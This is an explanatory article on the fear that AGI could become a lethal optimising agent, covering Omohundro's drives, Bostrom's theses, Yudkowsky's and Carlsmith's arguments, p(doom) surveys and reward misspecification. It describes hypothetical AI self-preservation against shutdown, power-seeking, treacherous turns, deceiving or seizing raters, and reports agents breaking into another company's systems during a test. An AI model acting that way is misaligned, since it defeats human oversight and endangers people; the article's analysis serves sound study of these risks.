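# Are AI alignment researchers worried that building AGI could produce a lethal optimising agent? The reasons for and against

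## What is a lethal optimising agent, and where did the fear of one come from?

A lethal optimising agent is a hypothetical AI system that pursues a goal so effectively, and with so little regard for people, that it kills them or permanently takes away their control over their future. People who fear that someone will build one are mainly worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies are openly trying to build AGI. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued about the danger since around 2000, and mathematicians and novelists raised versions of it long before then.

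### The terms

The fear concerns systems that are both agents and optimisers. An *agent* chooses and carries out actions over many steps in order to reach an outcome. A program that books a holiday is an agent if it compares flights, fills in the forms and tries another card if the payment fails. An *optimiser* searches among possible actions for those that score highest on some goal. A car's route planner does this when it compares many routes and returns the one with the earliest arrival time, but it is hardly an agent, since the driver carries out the route.

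The word *goal* is easier to misunderstand, because it suggests desires, or even consciousness. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, an essay that answers the philosopher David Chalmers's request for a canonical statement of the case, requires only that a system steer towards outcomes. The system does not need self-awareness, a separate component that stores the goal, or a single goal that never changes. A thermostat has a very simple goal in this sense, because it runs the heating for longer on cold days until the room reaches twenty degrees. A toaster on a timer has none, because it ejects the bread after two minutes whether the bread is brown or burnt. The fear is about systems with goals that reach some way into the future and enough capability to plan for them.

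One way to picture AGI is as a remote colleague who could do the accounts one week and fix a software fault the next, at least as well as a competent person. A *superintelligence* would be far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The world chess champion has no real chance against a good chess program on a phone, and a superintelligence would outmatch people just as badly in scientific research and persuasion.

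*Alignment* means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or people at large intend. The route planner is a small example of misalignment. Drivers want a quick trip that does not make life miserable for everyone along the way, but the planner scores routes only on travel time, so it sends lorries through a village and past the primary school.

### Three meanings of "lethal"

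Writers on this subject use "lethal" and "catastrophic" for at least three outcomes. In the first, many people die, perhaps billions, and the survivors rebuild. The second is human extinction. The third is disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, whether or not people die.

Arguments for mass death, extinction and disempowerment are often confused with one another. If an AI system could start a pandemic that kills a hundred million people, that is a reason to expect mass death, but not much reason to expect extinction, because reaching the most isolated people is much harder. If AI systems are likely to end up running governments and armies, that is a reason to expect disempowerment, which might involve no deaths. Sceptics make the reverse mistake when they argue that people would stay in charge because killing everyone would be hard.

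The distinction matters for reading the best-known statement of the fear. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, set a very low bar for calling a system aligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and he posted the essay on the forum LessWrong in June 2022. In it he disclaims any demand for proof, or for machines that share human values exactly. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out some decisive feat of engineering with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, about one person in eight. A few lines later *AGI Ruin* has the shorter version: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". (The original text has "fifty percent change", an evident misprint for "chance", and MIRI's later edited version keeps it.)

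Those two tests differ, because a system certain to kill two billion people and then stop would fail the first and pass the second. Yudkowsky treats the difference as unimportant because he thinks practically all the difficulty lies in getting the chance that everyone dies below 100 per cent, after which slightly more effort would probably bring it under five per cent. He gives no evidence for that estimate in the passage. Taken literally, the survivors test would also count an AGI as aligned if it spared everyone and ruled them for ever, which is far from what most researchers mean by the word. His claim that alignment is "lethally difficult" is therefore about extinction, and a reader can reject it and still expect mass death or disempowerment.

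### Misuse, accidents and malice

The agent that worries alignment researchers would have a goal of its own, and its plans would take into account people who might try to stop it. Other dangers from AI are real but lack these features. When a terrorist uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the goal belongs to the terrorist, and the police can end the danger by arresting him. When faulty code makes a hospital pump deliver ten times the right dose, patients may die, but the pump does nothing to stop a nurse from unplugging it.

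The fear doesn't depend on AI hating people. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* says the problem is AI that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people want, and dismisses as silly the Hollywood plot in which machines spontaneously turn evil. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. MIRI points out that such a system would have nothing against people, but they are made of atoms it could use to make paperclips.

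The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) warns in *The Superintelligent Will* against reading human motives into machines. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazines that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as though a giant insect would find them attractive. A machine need not inherit the human appetite for dominance, as sceptics often point out, or human kindness. Anyone who thinks an AI system would seek power therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on human nature.

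### From Butler to Omohundro

The earliest writers did not look for that reason. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to become the superior race and recommended destroying every one of them. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon surpass people and at some point take control.

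I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, gave an argument for the expectation. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement.

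Good wanted such a machine built early, and wrote in his opening sentence that the survival of mankind depended on it. He added that it would be the last invention people need make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote the passage often leave out that condition, as Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. By 1970 Good had worked out why an off switch might not be enough. In the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he describes a machine that disempowers people, with killing as a means. It chooses well-paid older men with no fear of losing their jobs as its operators, later replaces them with robots, and has its opponents first ridiculed and then, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

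In 1998, Good wrote in a biographical note that "survival" in his famous sentence should probably be replaced by "extinction". His stated reason was that international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover. Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, found the note among Good's papers. Good had changed his mind about the outcome, but he didn't add to his 1965 argument. That argument explains how machines might come to surpass people, but not why a machine would fail to be docile.

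In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), posted in 2007 and published the next year, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. His example, explained in the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to win games of chess. If somebody switches it off, it plays no more games, so it gives a very low score to any course of action that ends that way and acts to prevent it, even though no programmer gave it a wish to live. It also gathers resources, since more computing time and energy serve almost any goal, and its goal of winning at chess gives no weight to the harm done to whoever had them before.

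Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He was arguing for careful design, not predicting doom. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objected that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. That is true of actual chess programs, which search only positions on a board, and those positions include nothing about the program's power supply. But Omohundro's robot can model the effects of its actions on the world and on itself. His argument applies to systems of that kind, and the chess example cannot settle whether a given AI system is one of them, because that depends on how the system works.

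### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom separated two claims that earlier writers had run together, and most later discussion uses his names for them.

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On that definition, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach or working out the digits of pi.

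The natural objection is that a truly intelligent being would see that such a life was pointless or wrong. One of Bostrom's several replies draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis does not depend on Hume's view. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, a system could be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be an excellent planner.

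The reply succeeds, though partly by definition. Someone who takes "intelligence" to mean more than skill at finding means to ends can reject Bostrom's vocabulary, but a skilled planner with a strange goal would still be possible, and people would have to deal with it whatever it was called. The thesis is also weaker than many people who use it suppose. Bostrom explains in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility. It doesn't imply that a bad goal is likely, or that engineers could easily install a goal of their choice. He separately says that a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values. That forecast about engineering predates AI systems trained on vast quantities of human writing, and it needs its own evidence.

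*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. Bostrom lists five: continued existence, an unchanged goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An observer could therefore predict part of an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

A modest goal may not stop an agent from acquiring more and more resources. An agent whose only goal is to make exactly thirty-two paperclips might use them to check its count again and again, provided that checking didn't require it to give up anything it valued. Bostrom concludes that an agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would stop cooperating with humans if it came to expect more digits from a world without them. However, he claims only that "many" agents would pursue means such as acquiring resources, and he allows that an agent facing rivals of similar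 power might reason quite differently.

His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both theses to a wide readership, along with the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Muehlhauser traces that idea to Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, in which a computer worm fakes its own death to gain power unobserved.

### "AGI Ruin" and the chain of claims

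Bostrom had argued that an AI catastrophe was possible and that people had no right to assume it away. By 2022 Yudkowsky was arguing that it was close to certain on the course developers were following. *AGI Ruin* is an odd document for so influential a text. He introduces it as a poorly organised list of "individual rants", published because he had failed several times to write something better, and he tells readers who do not already accept orthogonality and instrumental convergence to start elsewhere. (The opening of MIRI's edited version supplies a short explanation of both.)

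In the first part of the list, he explains why he sees no easy way out. He expects AI to pass human ability quickly, as the program AlphaZero passed the accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also expects that within two years of one group becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to, so one group's caution would gain little time. He concludes that the first group would have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", one drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI, though he says he does not advocate this and means it as a rough gauge of the power required. In the second part, he argues that good behaviour instilled under safe conditions may not survive the move to dangerous ones. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, and guesses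 that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He is pessimistic because he believes that time is short and that developers get only one try at the dangerous level.

All this is argument and analogy, with hardly any experimental evidence, and the items on the list vary a good deal in strength. Behind them, and behind the milder versions of the fear, stands a chain of five claims:

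1. People will build highly capable AI agents.
2. The goals of those agents will differ from what people intended, in ways that matter.
3. The agents will seek power, because power serves those goals.
4. They will have the means to succeed against human resistance.
5. Nobody will stop them in time.

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* makes a similar argument from its own premises and concludes that early AGI with human-level ability in the hard sciences will very likely kill everyone. It qualifies most of its premises with "as a strong default" and acknowledges that people who hold the view reached it through many separate lines of evidence rather than a neat deduction. Setting out the premises still shows where a sceptic can challenge the argument. An agent with the wrong goal but no tendency to seek power would be faulty rather than lethal, and ordinary security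 could contain one that sought power without the means to get it.

If all five claims hold, humans would be disempowered. Extinction requires a further premise, that the agents would go on to kill the people they had defeated. The essay includes this premise in its account of instrumental convergence, arguing that humans are a possible threat and use up resources, so an agent with almost any goal that leaves out human welfare would kill them all if it had an easy and reliable way to do so. Someone who accepts the five claims but doubts this premise should expect humans to survive but no longer run the world.

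## How worried are alignment researchers, and how far do they agree?

Alignment researchers usually put a probability on the conclusion, known as a "p(doom)", rather than accept or reject the five claims outright. Their estimates run from about 5 per cent to near certainty. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leading figures, the middle half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 per cent. Machine-learning researchers in general are less worried, although about half of them put the risk at 10 per cent or more. These estimates are hard to compare because two people who both answer "10 per cent" may have different outcomes and time periods in mind.

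### Estimates from people who work on the risk

The February survey preceded the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only gathering for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25 per cent and the mean was 34. Nobody answered below 5 per cent or above 95, and nine of the 59 respondents gave 70 per cent or more.

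That question does not mention AI, so it also covers outcomes such as the collapse of civilisation followed by nuclear war. One respondent said that most of their probability came from outcomes of that sort. Another put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. A third did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. So the 25 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, which several respondents put much lower.

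The organisers acknowledged that the sample also leans towards worry. People who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to make a career of reducing it, and the 59 include only attendees who agreed to share their answers. One critic guessed that the organisers had invited a circle that accounts for about 30 per cent of the thinking on AI safety, and complained that attendees had been pointed to memos by its most prominent members before they voted. The organisers replied that many had probably answered before reading any of the memos. The average would presumably have been lower with more academic machine-learning researchers and higher with more of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI.

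When the organisers asked where extra effort should go, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. On average, they leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. These answers may depend more on how much attention each problem already gets than on how dangerous people think it is.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems nobody can trust, has separated the possible outcomes more carefully than most. He guesses that if AI systems take over, about half of the people alive at the time will die, on average across the ways it could go, and that there is a 25 per cent chance of human extinction in the following 300 years. His colleague Buck Shlegeris mostly agrees, and puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 per cent. Multiplying that by Greenblatt's 25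 per cent gives about a 9 per cent chance of a takeover in that decade that ends in extinction. Shlegeris's p(doom) could therefore be reported as 35 per cent or 9 per cent, depending on whether "doom" means takeover or extinction.

### Estimates from machine-learning researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Most of them do not work on alignment, so they have less of a professional stake in the danger. Korzekwa and others report that 2,778 researchers took part in October 2023. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

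AI Impacts published the next round of its survey in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. The researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. They kept 1,580 of the replies after discarding those from people they had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

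The median's doubling from 5 to 10 per cent overstates the change, since the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so when about half of a sample says 10 per cent or more, a few respondents can move the median from 5 to 10. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the latest respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25. In 2023, between 41 and 51 per cent, depending on the version, already gave around 10 per cent or more, according to figures from the study quoted in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024).

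The wording of a survey question can change the answers more than a year of news does. In the latest round, AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the typical answer was 2042. When it asked about the automation of every occupation instead, the answer was 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together, and the researchers cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. Wording has a smaller but still visible effect on answers about extinction. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, fewer than on any of the direct questions.

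The low response rate also leaves room for bias. Korzekwa and the other researchers checked the 2023 sample and found that most groups had replied at similar rates. But nobody knows how worried the non-respondents were, and researchers who think a lot about extinction may be more likely to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts also thinks it invited too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. The answers are also older than the publication date suggests, since the researchers collected them in December 2024.

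Critics have attacked the survey for its subject as well as its methods. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects it with effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The movement's critics say that speculation about the far future draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. This objection about priorities is a reason to ask other questions as well, but it does not show that the researchers misreported their beliefs.

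A study at Harvard shows how much self-selection can skew a survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of an audience arriving at an event about AI and extinction. On a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' figure and well above the average of the summit attendees who work on the problem professionally. Some of the difference may come from changes to the question and the two years between the surveys, but the audience chose to attend, so their answers cannot be taken to represent any wider group.

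In the most recent survey, a small one run from 1 to 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI research papers. According to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 per cent somewhat plausible, and 8 per cent not at all plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29 per cent expected it to be bad. Almost 40 per cent wanted companies to slow down work on the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey, perhaps the same one, in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping such work. These answers don't show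 how likely the researchers think extinction is, since a "major risk to humanity" could be much less severe, and a person can want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or lost jobs.

"Catastrophe" is an even broader term. In a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study counted anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than 100 billion dollars or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An expensive enough cyberattack would qualify even if it killed no one. An earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced an estimate of about 3 per cent for human extinction from AI this century. Excluding seven people who answered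 zero, the lowest 5 per cent of answers were below about one in a million and the highest 5 per cent were above 37 per cent.

### The debate after Jacob Coxon's resignation

Few people outside the field had heard of these estimates until September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and longest stage in building a language model. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his claim that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that this was not a marketing stunt and that executives who speak carefully to the press express fear in private.

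Coxon gave no probability, but the next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also reports him as saying that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low". His estimate is about systems that companies have yet to build, so it depends on how soon he expects them to be built and how he thinks they would behave.

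Other researchers gave similar numbers. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, believed there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade seemed a not unreasonable estimate. Axios reported these alongside Elon Musk's figure of up to 20 per cent and a 25 per cent estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which includes much besides extinction, so it isn't directly comparable with Hinton's.

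Advertising is a poor explanation of the estimates as a whole. Some people suspected Anthropic of using fear to promote itself, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of perhaps two trillion dollars. Companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, and this may colour what some executives say. But Coxon had just given up his job at Anthropic, the academics in the AI Impacts surveys had no shares to sell, and Yudkowsky had been making much bleaker predictions for years before Anthropic existed.

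Yudkowsky's position had not softened by 2025, when he and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they argue that AI will not stop at the human level, that the goals developers specify in training will not be the ones that matter in the end, and that engineers cannot inspect the plans of a neural network they have grown rather than designed. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. Unlike Hubinger's claim, theirs is conditional, so someone could agree with the whole book and still put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent, if they thought it 90 per cent likely that nobody would build a superintelligence by then.

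Paul Christiano's warning probably counted for more among researchers, because he had long been the best-known moderate. He had led alignment work at OpenAI, and he expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026, as he took up a safety role at OpenAI, he said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He expects people to lose control for good if someone builds a superintelligence without more robust alignment, and he says that most people could die in that case, though Semafor put his remarks under a headline about extinction.

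Similar warnings had been made before, but TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) says these were urgent because researchers inside leading laboratories had now given both a date and a probability. The warnings also followed the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down whenever safeguards could not keep pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* notes that Amodei had seen little sense in similar proposals in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents.

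The alarm spread well beyond the industry. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, which ended on 20 September, in which 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes a Politico poll in six Western countries, where more than half of adults in each saw at least a "moderate" risk of AI destroying humanity. These results matter to politicians, but they add almost no evidence about the risk itself, because most respondents were reacting to what the researchers had said.

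### Carlsmith's six premises

Two people can both put the risk at 10 per cent and disagree about almost all the reasoning behind that number. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to expose such disagreements in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

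The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
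| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | – |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | – |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | How could training produce an optimiser with the wrong goal? |
| 4. Some of them do seek power in this way, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% | Why would such an agent seek power over people?; Have real AI systems behaved this way? |
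| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | Could an AI kill everyone, given the weapons that already exist?; Would there be time to notice and stop it? |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | – |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe through disempowerment. None of the six premises includes a claim that anyone dies.

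Carlsmith explains why he did not give higher probabilities to the premises he doubted most. On the third premise, he thought it very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it meets. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many faults, unless the system was actively hiding them. On the fifth premise, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control. After losses on that scale, the world might well act to prevent worse, though he thought things would look dire by then.

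Carlsmith gives the third and fifth premises 40 per cent each, and moderate disagreements about them change the total a lot. A sceptic who gives each of them 25 per cent and accepts his other four figures gets a total of 2 per cent. A pessimist who gives each of them 80 per cent and accepts the same four figures gets about 21 per cent, roughly ten times as much. Carlsmith's own tests with low and high inputs gave totals from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

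In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent, without specifying which premises he had changed.

Recent progress in AI bears most directly on the first premise. Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070, whereas the typical respondent to the latest AI Impacts survey gives a 50 per cent chance that machines will beat people at every task by 2042. Raising the first premise alone to 95 per cent increases Carlsmith's total from 5.1 to 7.5 per cent. So someone very impressed by the AI systems of 2026 has some reason to worry more, but not many times more, unless those systems have also changed their mind about alignment or about whether people could regain control.

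Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, is often called the leading sceptic, and one of his best-known objections concerns this same premise. Fortune (2025) reports that, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he ruled out reaching human-level AI merely by making large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, bigger. According to the same article, more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence took a similar view. That view has since lost ground, but in the Cybernews survey of October 2026, 52 per cent of researchers still thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 22 per cent thought that it already existed. LeCun objects to one method, however, and somebody could find a better one. A delay of ten or twenty years would leave plenty of time before 2070, so accepting his point should lower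 Carlsmith's first figure only modestly and need not change the others.

Multiplying the probabilities of premises has a well-known weakness, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Few people like to give any premise 98 per cent, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to produce a lower final probability, whatever the argument's merits. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Someone who really lived in a world where AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power might rate the fifth premise far above 40 per cent. To address the problem, Carlsmith redid the calculation with three premises instead of six and again got about 5 per cent. He conceded that this was weak reassurance, since he was used to thinking in terms of the longer version. He also thought the true figure should be a point or two higher, because a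 catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so.

Carlsmith was also subject to a bias in the other direction, which arithmetic cannot correct, because he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom were worried about it. He tried to allow for this but said it was difficult. He also had a general sense that such specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

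### Do the probabilities mean anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, object to putting a probability on human extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down from records of similar houses. An astronomer can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth without such records, because the physics of orbits is well tested. For extinction by AI, there is neither a base rate nor a tested model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard these estimates as feelings expressed as numbers, and think governments should not base policy on them.

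Many of the people who offer these numbers partly agree that they are unreliable. Hinton said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it". A method whose result moves between 1 and 10 per cent with its author's mood does not measure the risk. Axios suggests that inside a laboratory a figure of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas a member of the public hears something like an engineer's warning about an aeroplane.

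Carlsmith wanted readers to treat his probabilities as very tentative, but thought them better than a phrase like "significant risk", which one reader will take to mean 2 per cent and another 60. With numbers on each premise, two people can find out where they differ. He also argued that nobody can avoid taking a position, since a government that leaves AI companies alone is betting that the danger is small, even if no official has written down a probability.

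Both sides are partly right, and they disagree less than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the difference between a p(doom) of 5 per cent and one of 15 per cent carries hardly any information, and that averaging a thousand guesses does not turn them into data. But their objection applies just as much to low numbers. Without a base rate or a tested model, nobody can justify being confident that the chance is one in a million either. The surveys do show that a large share of people with relevant knowledge do not regard the danger as negligible, which is a reason to examine the argument itself rather than rely on their opinion.

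A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, says that the best answer to whether AI will kill us all is that nobody knows, and the second best is probably not, but with worryingly high odds. It recommends the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys as the best available attempt at an answer, because the institute asks experts and practised forecasters for specific predictions and later checks their accuracy. If someone has often been right about AI in the short term, that is at least a reason to listen to their long-term forecasts.

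The experts' record so far is mixed, and they have tended to underestimate what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well the best AI system would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After newer systems had come out, the institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This doesn't show that the same experts are underestimating the chance of extinction. They were wrong about how fast AI would become capable, which is Carlsmith's first premise. Nobody yet has a track record on his third and fifth premises, where an error would change his overall estimate most.

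## How could training produce an optimiser with the wrong goal?

Developers train a modern AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it until the scores are good. Any goal it acquires is a by-product of those adjustments, not something the developers wrote in. In small experiments, this process has produced agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. Researchers disagree about whether it would also give a far more capable system a dangerous goal. Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard it is to build systems that would not seek power, largely depends on the answer.

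### How training works

A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. A training algorithm scores each output, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have improved the score, and shifts all the weights a little in the better direction. Engineers repeat this procedure, called *gradient descent*, a huge number of times.

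A language model first goes through this process with text, scoring well by predicting the next word. Developers then usually add *reinforcement learning*, in which the system attempts a task and receives a numerical reward for how well it did. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the designer never specifies how to carry out the task. The algorithm adjusts the system after its attempts, and after enough attempts the system can become highly competent.

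A reward is a number that determines which way the training algorithm shifts a network's weights, not a treat that the system enjoys or wants. It depends entirely on behaviour, so two networks that behave identically throughout training get identical rewards, even if they would do very different things in a situation that never came up. In the version of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky complains that nobody has a general method for putting a particular goal inside a network, or for checking that it is there. Researchers have since become better at looking inside networks. But Thorstad, who doubts the wider argument for catastrophe, accepts in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that even current systems remain hard to interpret.

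### Rewarding the wrong thing

The simplest way training could produce a wrong goal is through *reward misspecification*, which means rewarding a measurable stand-in for what people want, so that a system can score well while doing the wrong thing. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for the points it scored along the way, which seemed reasonable, but it learned to steer in circles collecting points for ever instead of winning. Thorstad mentions a case in which designers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes.

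Designers can change the reward when they see a boat going in circles. Misspecification is more worrying when the people scoring can't tell that anything is wrong. Developers often train language models on human ratings of their answers. If raters prefer a confident report with a hidden mistake to an honest one that admits failure, training strengthens whatever produced the confident report. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) thinks that careless feedback will by default lead advanced systems to pretend to be better aligned than they are, simply because it rewards pretending.

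Yudkowsky thinks a powerful system that aimed at high ratings would do best by deceiving or replacing the raters, and then keeping control of whatever records the ratings. This requires much more than the boat's behaviour did. A model can learn to flatter its raters without any plan, but to seize the rating system it must have the ratings themselves as its goal and plan far ahead.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

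A system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers reward exactly what they want. *Goal misgeneralisation* means learning a goal that gives good results in training and bad ones in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed how this happens in simple video games.

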